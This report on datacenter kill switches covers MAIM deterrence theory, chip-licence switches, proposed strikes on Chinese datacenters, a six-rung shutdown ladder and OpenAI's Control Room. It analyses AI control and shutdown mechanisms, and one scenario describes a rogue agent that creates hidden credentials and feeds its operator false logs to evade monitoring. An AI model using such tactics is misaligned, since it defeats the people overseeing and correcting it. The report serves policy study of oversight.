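# Kill switches on AI datacenters as a tool of deterrence

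## What a datacenter kill switch is and who might hold it

In the debate about artificial intelligence (AI), a kill switch is any prepared means of quickly stopping an AI system or the computing it runs on. One kind would shut down AI datacenters, the buildings full of specialised chips where companies train and run their most capable models. Governments have mostly discussed kill switches as safety devices for stopping an AI system that has gone wrong. A smaller literature considers how states might use them to influence one another. A government's ability to shut down its own or others' datacenters on command might deter a rival from a dangerous project, give a seller of chips leverage over the buyer, or reassure a country that fears falling behind. Much depends on whether the switch is held by the government of the country where the datacenter stands, the state that supplied the chips,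 or a rival state acting alone or with others. Public debate often treats these cases as the same, though they share little besides the hardware.

### Datacenters, training and weights

Epoch AI, a research organisation that maintains a public database of the largest sites, treats neighbouring buildings as a single AI datacenter if they have a common owner or operator and run hardware specialised for AI. This hardware is mainly graphics processing units (GPUs) from the US company Nvidia or comparable chips that Google and Amazon deploy in their own facilities. The chips need electricity, cooling and network connections. A facility switch is a kill switch that cuts off one of these to all or part of a datacenter.

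Epoch AI estimates that the chips and servers at the largest site, Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee, can draw 1,246 megawatts and have the computing capacity of almost 1.5 million Nvidia H100 chips. The city of San Diego draws about 800 megawatts on average, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026). The 99 sites in the database could together draw 20.4 gigawatts, including cooling and other overheads, compared with New York City's peak demand of 11 gigawatts. Most of the large sites are in the United States, including 15 in Texas.

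Companies use these datacenters to train AI models and to run them. A model is a network of many connected processing units, and its weights are the numbers that set the strength of each connection. During training, developers feed the model enormous quantities of text, images or other data, and an algorithm adjusts the weights when the model makes mistakes. The heaviest stage takes weeks or months and occupies tens or hundreds of thousands of chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts. Running the finished model is called inference, and in this stage the model uses its fixed weights to answer a question or carry out a task. A single answer needs very little computing compared with a training run, but there are so many users that inference takes up most AI computing, as Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) pointed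 out in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*.

The effect of a kill switch depends on whether training has finished. Shutting down the datacenter during training leaves the developer with an unfinished model. After training, the weights exist as a file, and anyone with a copy can run the model in another building. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026), a Brown University white paper on cutting electricity to datacenters, describes the sites that can run a model as "more numerous, smaller and less visible" than those that could have trained it. If a developer has published the weights for download, nobody can recall them.

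Why, then, aim at buildings at all? The main argument comes from Sastry and colleagues, who compared computing power with the other inputs to AI. Data, algorithms and trained models are information, which people can copy and send abroad at almost no cost. Chips are objects. The authors listed four properties that follow from this or accompany it:

- Outsiders can detect large-scale AI work, because it takes thousands of chips in a big building with a heavy power supply. Epoch's analysts find sites through satellite images and permits, and can often infer a site's capacity from the cooling equipment visible on the outside.
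- A government can exclude someone from using chips. The United States has done so since October 2022, when it prohibited the sale of the most relevant ones to Chinese organisations.
- Officials can measure computing power, and so can write rules around a number.
- A few companies dominate key steps in making advanced chips, so a rule that binds those few reaches nearly every buyer.

This makes chips in known buildings an unusually good but incomplete point of control. Epoch's researchers acknowledge that sites below 100 megawatts are harder to find and can add up to a significant total. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes advances in decentralised training, in which developers spread the work over several datacenters, and concludes that many projects now depend less on one big site. Sastry and colleagues warned that some specialised models could be dangerous even though they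 need little computing power. A switch on the largest datacenters would therefore mainly affect the most ambitious projects, which are also the ones that worry rival governments most.

### From the refinery to the server hall

The term "kill switch" comes from machinery. *AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026), a guide for policymakers from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), compares AI kill switches to the emergency shutdown systems at refineries and chemical plants, which halt an industrial process when hazardous conditions appear. An AI kill switch would similarly interrupt an AI system's operation rapidly, or restrict any activity contributing to harm.

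The CSET guide distinguishes several levels of an AI system where a kill switch could be placed, from the chips and the power supply up to the software and the networks through which the system acts. At each level, someone has the technical control to carry out a shutdown order, and that person or organization may be neither the developer nor the owner of the technology. Interventions at each level can be narrow or broad. An operator can disconnect one chip or an entire datacenter, and a network provider can block one internet address or cut the connections between many. Broader actions do more damage to uninvolved users.

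A datacenter kill switch resembles an industrial one more in its purpose than in how it works. Mark Nitzberg, who directs the Center for Human-Compatible AI at the University of California, Berkeley, describes the factory version in *What even is an AI kill switch?* as "one big switch, and it shuts off all the machines in the factory". He thought that for AI the idea was "more of an aspiration than a reality". A refinery's engineers know which process is overheating and which valve controls it. Powerful AI systems, however, run across many computers, so there is no single plug to pull, according to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes*. Before ordering a shutdown, officials would have to find out where the trouble is coming from, the least disruptive way to stop it, who controls that mechanism and how to reach them. They would also need a way to check that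 the shutdown had worked.

A datacenter switch avoids part of this problem because its operator only needs to know where the AI system is running, not understand what it is doing. But using the switch also stops everything else in the building.

### Brake or deterrent

People want kill switches for two different purposes. They can serve as an emergency brake that stops a system already causing harm, or as a deterrent that changes what a government or company chooses to do beforehand.

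The more familiar use of a kill switch is as a brake. The extreme case is loss of control, when human oversight fails to constrain an autonomous AI system. Colgan and colleagues make cutting grid power the last of six steps in a response because it is the least precise and the costliest. Authorities would cut power only after five other measures had failed or come too late: monitoring, revoking the system's passwords and network access, a shutdown by the developer, a shutdown by the datacenter's operator, and a forced network disconnection.

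A kill switch that works well in an emergency can be a poor deterrent, and vice versa. If an operator needs six hours to shut down a campus, the switch is close to useless against an AI agent that can copy itself to other machines within minutes, but the delay hardly matters for stopping a training run with three months left. A switch that no foreign government knows about may work perfectly in an emergency, but it will deter nobody because deterrence depends on what the other side believes.

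Reluctance to use the switch weakens it both as a brake and as a deterrent. Michael Vermeer, a physical scientist at the RAND Corporation, a US research institute, told Hall that cutting off a system at a single location is "probably technically trivial", but that the incentives do not favour using the switch because a shutdown brings competitive and operational costs. Whoever holds the switch may therefore use it too late, and a rival who can also see those costs may conclude in advance that nobody will use it at all.

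Most 2026 proposals are for a kill switch that acts as a brake on AI. In the United States, for instance, the bipartisan AI Kill Switch Act would require developers of advanced AI to maintain the ability to slow down, suspend or shut down their products. Even for this simpler purpose, the basic choices remain open. In *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, Frazier (2026) finds it unclear who would activate a kill switch, what that would trigger and when it would be justified.

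Kill switches as a deterrent are discussed mainly in research papers. One of them, *Against racing to AGI* (2025), presents deterrence as a promising alternative to a race between states to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people across most intellectual work. States that deter each other slow each other down. The paper also concedes that deterrence risks military escalation and would probably delay AI progress without stopping it permanently. So the proposals closest to becoming law are meant to slow or stop AI systems, and their drafters had little reason to consider whether they would deter a foreign government.

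### Three possible holders

**The host government.** A state has legal authority over the datacenters on its soil and could require their operators to prepare for a shutdown order. In the UK Parliament, the Labour MP Alex Sobel put forward *Amendment NC12 to Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026), which could give a minister the power to order a datacenter to shut down in an AI emergency that posed a catastrophic risk. Operators would have to install the necessary equipment and hold regular exercises. The government rejected the idea in September, arguing that blocking dangerous models inside Britain would achieve little if the same systems remained available elsewhere, according to Slashdot's *UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI* (2026), which relays BBC reporting. The following month, ministers proposed their own clause, which,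 according to Smith's *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (2026), would give the government broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their platforms.

The British objection shows the limit of this first kind of switch. A host government can stop what runs in datacenters at home but has no direct control over a rival's, so it could affect what happens abroad only indirectly, for example by showing a nervous rival that a project can be stopped.

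**The chip supplier.** A state whose companies make the chips could keep some control over them after the sale. The usual mechanism is an operating licence, a signed permission that expires. Without a valid licence, the chip stops working or slows down. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, proposed chips of this sort in 2024, according to Axios. The licence issuer could shut down a foreign datacenter without sending a command, simply by not renewing its licences. Nitzberg described a strict version to Hall, in which each chip would need a new message from the authorities every minute.

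The US government has already cut off foreign users of AI without a datacenter kill switch. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered the AI company Anthropic to bar all foreign nationals from its two newest models. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality on that scale, so the order in effect shut the models down worldwide, according to Small Wars Journal's *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026). The order did not affect the chips in foreign datacenters, but it showed foreign customers how suddenly a supplier state can act.

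**A rival state or a joint body** might hold the switch. A government might consider giving a rival a switch over its own AI because its promise to hold back may not be believed otherwise. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026), a paper on how the United States could make such a promise credible, discusses compute escrow, which means keeping a state's AI chips where another party can seize or disable them if the state breaks its promise. The United States would house a significant number of chips in a jurisdiction over which it has little control, and would keep using them remotely for training and inference. The paper acknowledges weaknesses in the idea, including that the potential gains from powerful AI are so large that putting at risk as much hardware as is politically feasible may not change a government's calculation much.

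Two or more states could also set up and jointly control a mechanism for shutting down AI projects, known as a joint off-switch. Without such an agreement, a rival could still disable a datacenter by cyberattack or by force. That threat is the basis of Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), a proposed situation in which states hold back from a bid for AI dominance because rivals would sabotage it.

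### The vocabulary of deterrence

Deterring someone means keeping them from doing something they might want to do. *What Deters and Why* (2018), a RAND study of how states prevent attacks on their allies, notes that the narrowest common definition of deterrence covers only military threats, while a broader one includes economic sanctions and diplomatic exclusion. A supplier that lets chip licences expire uses no military force, so most of this report's subject falls under the broader definition.

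There are two basic ways to deter an act, and states often combine them. Deterrence by denial makes the act unlikely to succeed. For example, a government may not bother to begin a five-month training run if it knows that a rival can stop the datacenter in the fourth month. Deterrence by punishment threatens harm in response to the act. A supplier could warn a buyer that if it lends its chips to a hostile army, the supplier will shut down every licensed datacenter in the buyer's country, including those that serve banks and hospitals. Such punishment can deter the buyer even if it leaves the forbidden project untouched, as long as the harm outweighs the project's value.

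Compellence means using a threat to make someone do or stop something, rather than to keep them from starting. A supplier would be using compellence if it threatened to let the licences expire unless the buyer stopped a training run already under way.

Any deterrent threat needs assurance, the promise that whoever complies will not be harmed anyway. For a datacenter, the supplier might promise to keep renewing the licences as long as the buyer respects the agreed limits. The RAND study finds that deterrence fails as often through an aggressor's paranoia and desperation as through opportunism, which is a reason to take assurance seriously. A government that expects to lose its chips whatever it does gains nothing by holding back, and it may decide to finish its most important training run while the chips still work.

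## When the threat of a shutdown would deter a rival state

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) makes the best-known argument that states would shut down one another's AI projects. The paper is by Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, who was then running the data company Scale AI. They expect that no great power would let a rival alone build superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. They named the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the mutual assured destruction (MAD) of the nuclear age.

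MAIM relies on the threat of sabotage, by hackers or if necessary by missiles, and does not require a kill switch. A switch matters to the theory as a possible substitute for these methods, so it helps to know first where the threat of sabotage is strong and where it fails.

### Why states might sabotage each other's projects

The argument starts from the premise that a state that alone possessed superintelligence would have a decisive strategic advantage, meaning enough power to impose its preferred outcome on all rivals and keep doing so. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to the theory's critics, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) attribute this advantage less to any particular weapon than to the speed at which such a state could invent and field new ones. Some of these weapons might defeat nuclear deterrence. In a podcast episode, *Dan Hendrycks on National Security in the Age of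 Superintelligent AI* (Frazier, Hendrycks and Patja, 2025), Hendrycks gave the example of AI that makes the oceans more transparent, so that a country could find its enemy's nuclear submarines.

The lead would also have to widen before anyone else caught up. Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney, two critics of MAIM, doubt that it would, since American and Chinese AI are probably only months apart. Hendrycks and Khoja answer by pointing to what they call an intelligence recursion, in which AI systems do all the research needed to build the next generation of AI. Hendrycks described it to Frazier as a company going from about 200 researchers to 100,000, each working at 100 times human speed. A head start of a few months could then be a large advantage. The theory depends heavily on research speeding up that much.

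Rivals could not rely on the leader's good intentions. An American promise to use superintelligence only for peaceful purposes would not reassure Russia. Even if the promise were sincere, a recursion with little human oversight might end in loss of control, which would endanger the leader's allies as well as its enemies.

Sabotage also has to be feasible, and Hendrycks and Khoja think it is. The most advanced AI needs datacenters so large and hot that they are hard to build underground. Security at most AI companies was lax when they wrote in 2025, and the supply chains for the best chips are fragile enough for a powerful state to block them for months or years. A government could fix these weaknesses only slowly, and doing so would slow its AI project.

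If this argument is right, Delaney writes in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, great powers will attack foreign AI datacenters through cyberspace or even strike the computing and energy infrastructure behind them. A government that expects such an attack has less reason to start the project that would provoke it. Wildeford, Delaney and David Abecassis question whether governments have enough foresight to consider measures this aggressive. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that intelligence agencies and cyber commands already spy on rivals and prepare to disrupt their technology. Their reply is a good reason to expect that governments will have plans for such attacks, but a weaker reason to expect that a president would approve them.

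*Superintelligence Strategy* arranges the possible attacks on an escalation ladder:

1. Espionage, to learn what the rival is building and where.
2. Covert sabotage, such as quietly corrupting a training run so that the finished model disappoints.
3. Overt cyberattacks, for example on a datacenter's cooling or a nearby power plant.
4. Physical strikes on the datacenters.
5. Broader hostilities, which threaten things that have nothing to do with AI.

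Starting with a smaller measure gives the other side a chance to back down. It also lets the attacker find out whether that measure is enough, according to *Refining MAIM* (2025), a critique from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which favours stopping the development of superintelligence.

The comparison with nuclear weapons is only partly apt, because MAD threatens retaliation after an attack, whereas MAIM threatens to stop a project before it finishes. That makes MAIM mainly deterrence by denial. Hendrycks and Khoja liken it to American efforts to disrupt Iran's nuclear programme. The saboteur need not reveal itself, because a builder who expects the project to fail has reason to hold back regardless of who causes the failure.

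Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argue that one part of nuclear history does carry over. In the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972, the United States and the Soviet Union limited their defences against incoming missiles. A country safe from retaliation might be tempted to attack first, so both agreed to stay vulnerable. The three argue that states should likewise refrain from fortifying their largest datacenters, since a rival could read the fortification as preparation for a bid for dominance. This advice is awkward for anyone responsible for a datacenter's security, because criminals and terrorists may be able to exploit the same weaknesses as a rival government.

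To keep the standoff stable, the paper also proposes that states make the escalation ladder clear to one another, so that nobody mistakes a limited cyberattack for the start of a war. They should build large datacenters away from cities and give each other enough information to tell a dangerous project from an ordinary consumer service. The paper also proposes a joint off-switch, which in principle could keep datacenters vulnerable to the rival state, as the ABM analogy requires, without exposing them to everyone else.

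### How likely a shutdown has to be

A small calculation, with numbers invented for illustration, shows what such a threat must achieve. Suppose a government is considering a bid for superintelligence. It would gain G if the project succeeded and lose S if a rival detected and stopped it. S covers whatever the failed attempt costs compared with never having tried, such as ruined chips, wasted money and any wider retaliation. Let q be the chance that the rival detects and stops the project in time, and count holding back as zero. The expected value of going ahead is then

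(1 − q) × G − q × S.

The threat deters the builder when this is negative, which happens when

q > G / (G + S).

If the rival's gain from success (G) is 9 and its loss from being stopped (S) is 1, the chance of being stopped must exceed 0.9 to deter it. Raising S to 3 lowers the requirement to 0.75. When the gain is very large, deterrence therefore requires a nearly certain shutdown, unless the rival would also lose a lot by failing.

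The formula leaves out a good deal. MIRI's critique, which draws on *Understanding Deterrence* by the RAND political scientist Michael Mazarr, gives a fuller list of what a deterrent needs:

1. The builder cannot reach the forbidden goal without crossing a red line, a stated limit that triggers a response.
2. The rival can detect when someone crosses it.
3. The rival can explain clearly where it lies.
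4. The builder believes that the rival is able to carry out the threat.
5. The builder believes that the rival is willing to do so.
6. The threatened cost outweighs the possible gain.
7. The builder responds to costs and benefits at all.

The first five conditions mostly affect q, and the sixth is the inequality. The seventh does not require perfect rationality. MIRI points out that a cautious leadership might hold back even when the expected value favours going ahead, because it dreads losing an enormous investment. Fear or ambition could also push leaders to go ahead when the expected value favours holding back.

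In a 2025 assessment of MAIM, RAND researchers Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Mazarr questioned whether sabotage would harm a state enough to deter it. They concluded, in a passage that Hendrycks and Khoja quote, that even a credible threat might fail. A government loses its programme whether it halts the programme itself or a rival sabotages it. In the calculation, S is therefore close to zero, so q must be close to one. Abecassis makes a similar objection.

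Hendrycks and Khoja respond that MAIM can be useful even against a state determined to race. Threats tied to especially risky methods, such as an intelligence recursion, could steer the builder towards safer ones. The builder would also have to spend money on protection that it could have spent on research. If it pressed on through repeated warnings, its rivals would have ample evidence of its intentions. These are real benefits, but a slower and more visible race is less than the theory's name implies. Hendrycks and Khoja also say they don't believe a state would pursue dominance at all costs if it expected such a response, but their essay offers no new evidence on this disputed point.

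Restraint should not always be counted as zero, because a government that holds back may fear that its rival will not. MIRI thinks this fear could be a powerful motive for racing. If restraint carries an expected loss of F, the required chance of being stopped rises to (G + F) / (G + S). With G at 9, S at 3 and F at 2, this is about 0.92 instead of 0.75. Once F is as large as S, no threat of this kind is enough, however reliable. Each side therefore needs to believe that the other's project would be stopped too, so MAIM depends more on the threat being mutual than the one-sided calculation suggests.

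Even successful sabotage may only delay a rival's training. Developers save copies of a model during training and can return to the last good one, and they watch its performance closely enough to notice many kinds of tampering. Cyberattacks that destroy hardware may also do limited damage. MIRI cites Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged centrifuges at an Iranian uranium enrichment plant but probably affected only 11% of the machines it could have reached. AI chips spread over several sites and operators would be even harder to attack, and an operator who spotted an attack could turn off the power to stop it spreading.

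MIRI's critique also draws on first-hand observation of tabletop exercises in which players representing the United States and China sabotaged each other's AI projects. Both sides commonly carried on more slowly, and espionage, cyberattacks and even strikes did not halt AI development in any of the observed games. As MIRI concedes, games with a handful of players are weak evidence about governments. But sabotage is a weaker deterrent if it only delays a project. A builder that faces a 90% chance of being stopped on each attempt, and can start again every time, has a better than even chance of succeeding by the seventh attempt.

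MIRI concludes that a threat strong enough to deter would probably have to extend beyond the AI project to other assets or general hostilities. This would raise S and turn deterrence by denial into deterrence by punishment, with a much greater risk of war.

### Red lines, timing and visibility

The chance q is the product of the chances that the rival notices the project in time, decides to act, and then succeeds in stopping it. If each is 0.9, q is only about 0.73, which is too low to deter even when S is 3.

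Noticing in time depends on where the red line lies. Hendrycks has proposed drawing it at fully automated AI research, in which thousands of AI systems build their successors. MIRI objects that this leaves almost no margin for error, because by then the rival already has AI capable of the recursive self-improvement that people fear. The rival could also approach the line gradually, handing a little more of the research to AI each month, with no single month giving other states an obvious reason to attack. Drawing the line at a lower level of ability is difficult too, because models improve across many skills at once, developers often cannot predict how good the next model will be, and a model can become much more capable after its main training ends.

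Analysts disagree about how much time a rival would have to act. Abecassis argues that a recursion could produce superintelligence within days or weeks, too fast for anybody to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja say that in most projections it would take months to years. They add that if a recursion proved too fast, the same transparency arrangements could support an earlier red line.

Hendrycks and Khoja also argue that deterrence does not need a precise line. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response. They have not specified how destructive, yet no country has used a cyberattack to take down the US power grid. Laws also work with vague words like "reasonable". Hendrycks and Khoja accept that some thresholds, such as "AGI", are too vague to be useful, but expect continuing talks between states to clarify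 the rest.

The power grid example gives the argument only limited support, because everyone would know within minutes that the grid had failed, and the uncertainty would be about how the United States might respond. With automated research, a foreign government may be unsure whether a violation has happened at all. That doubt gives a builder hope of getting away with the project, whereas uncertainty about the response can make it cautious.

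Jason Ross Arnold's criticism in AI Frontiers, *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), centres on detection. (Hendrycks edits the magazine, which also ran his and Khoja's reply.) Chips and datacenters are the easiest to watch, but they may be poor measures of progress. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised American officials and developers with R1, a model that needed much less money and infrastructure than its leading US counterparts. Arnold expects progress to come in sudden bursts and across many laboratories, at least a dozen of them in the United States. Espionage could reveal more, but information that helps a government monitor a rival also helps that government catch up, so the rival has good reason to treat spying as theft.

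Washington might see China stockpiling chips for a national cloud computing service and mistakenly conclude that it was racing to superintelligence. Or its spies might overlook a new model design and fail to detect a real attempt. Since missing a real attempt could be fatal, a frightened government will lean towards assuming the worst. Its rival knows this and may decide to attack first, which is why Arnold considers the situation deeply unstable.

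Rehman and his RAND colleagues likewise warned of premature attacks based on poor intelligence, and called the threat of sabotage "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja reject that charge, arguing that a bid for total dominance is itself unilateral and coercive, and that threatening to stop it is closer to self-defence. They agree that poor visibility and sudden breakthroughs make conflict more likely, but blame the race to superintelligence, since these dangers would exist without MAIM. This answers only part of the objection, because although a government can misread a rival's purchases under any doctrine, its response depends on whether it has spent years preparing to sabotage datacenters and publicly threatening to do so.

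Their more constructive reply is that MAIM would give states a reason to accept transparency, including checks on where chips are and inspections of datacenters. MIRI finds this circular, because a state would need a credible threat to obtain the transparency but would need the transparency to know when to carry out the threat. The state could avoid this problem by threatening something unrelated to dangerous AI, but the other side would have good reason to resist such blackmail.

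MIRI would rather draw the red line much earlier, at the making of advanced chips or their concentration in datacenters. Foreign governments can monitor these more easily than they can judge a model's capabilities, but states would also have to give up some harmless and valuable uses of AI. An early line suits a datacenter switch because the rival would be monitoring the same datacenters it could shut down. The rival could also act before training produced a set of weights that someone could copy to another building.

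### The proposal to bomb Chinese datacenters

A builder must also believe that its rival would rather carry out the threat than let the project continue. In another invented example, the rival would suffer a harm of 10 if the project succeeded, and an action certain to stop it would bring the rival a harm of 5 through retaliation and the risk of war. Acting makes sense only if the rival thinks the project has more than an even chance of succeeding. If the action would bring a harm of only 1, a chance above one in ten is enough. The threat is therefore easier to believe when carrying it out would harm the rival less.

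In September 2026, the most drastic option, military strikes, received considerable public attention. *US urged to consider military strikes to stop China achieving AGI first* (The Star, 2026) attributed the call to a former White House staffer. A week later, *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of AGI* (Collins, 2026) attributed it to a former Obama administration official.

The official was Jacob Stokes, now at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), and the original statement was his report *Superpowers and AGI*, which CNAS published on 27 August 2026. Stokes considers what the United States and China would do if AGI were imminent or already existed, but he does not predict whether or when it will arrive. His nine recommendations to US policymakers include running a scenario exercise "to test when and how the United States might intervene" against a Chinese AGI project,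 opening diplomatic channels with China, and tracking the inputs to AGI.

A state that had fallen behind could try to sabotage the leader's systems by physical infiltration or cyberattack, and Stokes thinks that cyberattacks "might not provoke large-scale retaliation", according to Wilkins (2026), in *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes*. Conventional munitions can also destroy datacenters, according to the report, but Stokes calls this the most dangerous option and the most likely to lead to war, as the French site Developpez.com noted in *Un ancien responsable de l'administration Obama estime qu'il est temps d'envisager des frappes militaires*. At an online event in early September, he said that the Defense Department, the National Security Agency and others should begin to work out what intelligence they would need to justify such actions. It is therefore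 fair to say that he urged them to consider strikes, but "Bomb Chinese data centers" misrepresents a contingency to plan for as a policy.

The report also finds less reason to strike than *Superintelligence Strategy* does. CNAS argues that building AGI would not automatically make either country dominant, because the country would still have to turn the technology into wealth, power and influence, and that could prove unworkable. It adds that China's AI community does not treat AGI as a guiding goal, as Silicon Valley's does, and might never do so. If that is right, the harm the United States would prevent by attacking is smaller and less certain, while the consequences of attacking remain just as serious.

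Before Stokes, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent critic of AI development, had raised the idea of bombing datacenters. He wrote in *Time* in 2023 that countries should agree to a moratorium on the most advanced AI and be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike. His strikes would enforce an international agreement, whereas Stokes was considering a contest between two powers without one. Datacenters have already been attacked in an ordinary conflict, when Iran bombed Amazon sites in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain in March 2026.

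China could respond in ways that Iran's targets could not. William Hartung, an arms analyst at the Project on Government Oversight in Washington, called the idea reckless and warned of a shooting war between nuclear-armed states. Hu Xijin, a former chief editor in China's state media, wrote that Chinese retaliation would reach beyond the Asia-Pacific and include missiles fired at the US mainland, according to 三立新聞網, a Taiwanese news channel. Hu does not speak for the Chinese government, but Chinese planners know that any American president would have to weigh the possibility of such retaliation before ordering a strike.

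Hendrycks told Frazier that strikes on datacenters would be "pretty needless". He said a good deterrent should be credible and cause as little escalation as possible, and that disabling the power plant that supplies a datacenter would be enough. Attacking a plant that also serves a city would be much more provocative, he added, which is one reason to build datacenters in remote places. He was describing a possible future situation and did not suggest that China was already thinking this way.

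### What a prepared switch would change

A kill switch is meant to stop the computing, as bombing the datacenter or attacking its power plant would, but without damaging the building or harming anyone in it. A switch helps with two weaknesses in the threat of an attack. Equipment installed and tested in advance is more likely to work than an improvised attack, and a rival is more likely to act when it has less to fear from retaliation.

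But a gentler method also makes failure less painful for the builder, because the operator can turn paused chips back on and resume training from the last saved copy, whereas a strike destroys the chips. The following numbers, also invented, show how the two effects can work against each other. G is 9 throughout.

| | Strike | Prepared switch |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the rival detects the project in time | 0.90 | 0.90 |
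| Chance that it then acts | 0.60 | 0.95 |
| Chance that the action stops the project | 0.80 | 0.99 |
| Resulting chance of being stopped (q) | 0.43 | 0.85 |
| Builder's loss if stopped (S) | 3 | 1 |
| Chance needed to deter | 0.75 | 0.90 |

The switch nearly doubles the chance that the builder is stopped, but it still fails to deter because the builder now risks less by trying. For the switch to deter, the rival would have to detect the project in time in about 96% of cases. Once shutting down is easy, most of the remaining difficulty is knowing when to do it, and a switch doesn't help with that.

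A reversible switch therefore deters mainly by denial, so the shutdown has to last as long as the builder would otherwise continue. A two-week pause in a six-month training run would deter almost no one. The rival could also threaten a punishment, such as shutting down the builder's other datacenters. This would raise S but bring back some of the escalation that the switch was supposed to avoid.

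It is also unclear how a rival would gain control of the switch. It could secretly break into the controls of a datacenter or its power supply, but such access makes a poor deterrent. The builder can't be deterred by a switch it doesn't know about, and if the rival reveals the switch, the builder's engineers will look for the intrusion and remove it. Alternatively, the builder could agree to give the rival access, as with a joint off-switch, but a government would presumably do so only if it received something comparable in return.

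Finally, a state that can act more easily will act on weaker suspicions. In the earlier example, the rival had needed to think a dangerous project more likely than not to succeed, but it would now act on a chance of just over one in ten. Many of those shutdowns would turn out to be unnecessary. A mistaken shutdown does far less damage than a mistaken missile strike, and the holder of the switch can reverse it and apologize. But a government whose datacenters are shut down every few months over harmless projects has little assurance that restraint will protect it, and good reason to look for a way around the switch.

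## Shutting down a whole datacenter by power, network or operator order

In the last section's example, a prepared switch had a 99% chance of stopping a project once somebody decided to use it. Whether a real switch could come close depends on practical details, such as who can open the breakers and how much diesel the backup generators have. The developer can halt the jobs, the operator can shut down the building, carriers can cut the network, and the utility can cut grid power. These methods work at different speeds and disrupt different bystanders.

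The Brown University white paper examines these methods in the most detail. Colgan and colleagues asked how US authorities could stop an AI system that had escaped its deployer's control, and left international coordination aside. But backup generators and uncooperative operators would also obstruct a government that wanted to stop a project for strategic reasons. The paper treats its six steps as the rungs of a ladder, and for each it names who must act and why that might fail:

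| Rung | Action | Who must act | Why it might fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Detection and monitoring | Developer, deployer | The system hides what it is doing, or nobody is watching closely enough |
| 2 | Voluntary network disconnection, cancelling passwords and access | Developer, cloud provider | The system holds accounts that no human knows about |
| 3 | Shutdown of the model | Developer | Copies already run on machines the developer does not control |
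| 4 | Shutdown of the facility | Datacenter operator | The operator is unwilling, unreachable or compromised |
| 5 | Forced network disconnection | Carriers, internet exchanges, building operator | Many private companies must act, and one missed connection is a problem |
| 6 | Disconnection from the grid | Utility, grid operator, government | Backup power keeps the site running, or the system uses computers abroad |

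### When someone would want to cut the power

Cutting the power makes the most sense in moderately severe emergencies. In a threat to civilisation, officials might quickly override legal and organisational obstacles, and in a minor incident the developer can usually deal with the problem in software. Colgan and colleagues therefore constructed a scenario in which a moderately capable system runs on hardware people can find, but no developer can switch it off.

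In their scenario, a mid-sized firm licenses a leading developer's model and adapts it into an AI agent that carries out commercial cyber operations on its own. The firm runs the agent in a colocation datacenter, where many companies rent space or capacity. The licence limits what the firm may build and sell but gives the developer no control over the adapted agent or its hardware, so rung 3 fails.

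Over several weeks the agent breaks into a few hundred organisations, including utilities and hospital systems. It creates new credentials for itself under the firm's verified billing account, and nobody has a complete list of what it can reach, so rung 2 fails as well. It extracts payments disguised as consulting fees and adapts faster than defenders do. It also feeds the firm false logs, so the firm's own monitoring doesn't detect it. By the time anyone notices, the remaining options are to go through the building's operator, the network carriers or the power company.

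The paper lists four ways in which the higher-precision measures can fail. The developer may be unwilling to act, or unable to. The agent may have turned the developer's own credentials and monitoring against it, or the people responsible may not agree in time that they have lost control. All four would be very unlikely to happen at once if they were independent, but a capable AI system could cause them deliberately by deceiving, persuading or coercing the people in charge.

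A government determined to finish an AI project could order the developer and the operator to carry on. A rival would then have to rely on methods that don't need their help.

### The developer halts the jobs

A developer can stop a single job and leave the rest of the datacenter running. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system, in use by November 2026, that tracks the company's research workloads and halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop or pause a job. The system is one of the safeguards behind the approach described in *Managing frontier AI risk*, OpenAI's November 2026 overview of how it handles its models from training to release.

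凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes how OpenAI can stop a training job. A monitoring model checks the reasoning and actions of the model in training. If it finds a serious problem, it can send the job's identification number to Control Room, which marks the job as stopped. The next time the job requests output from the model, the software that runs the model checks whether the job still has permission and rejects the request. The stop can take up to 35 seconds because that software temporarily stores recent permissions and may briefly rely on an old one. OpenAI is trying to make the stop immediate.

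If Control Room breaks down, or somebody switches it off or tampers with it, the software refuses all requests that depend on it until the service returns. An attacker therefore can't keep a job running by disabling the switch, but an ordinary fault in Control Room can halt a lot of legitimate research.

Control Room covers all of OpenAI's research jobs on its most advanced models, and the company is extending it to other research. The models that serve the public run on a separate, more centralised architecture with its own shutdown procedures, so the 35-second figure does not apply to ChatGPT. Control Room also would not stop a copy of the weights running on somebody else's machines. It works by refusing to supply output, which works in the later stages of training, when a model practises tasks and learns from the results. In the first and usually longest stage, a model learns from a fixed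 body of text without being asked for answers, so refusing output would presumably not interrupt the training.

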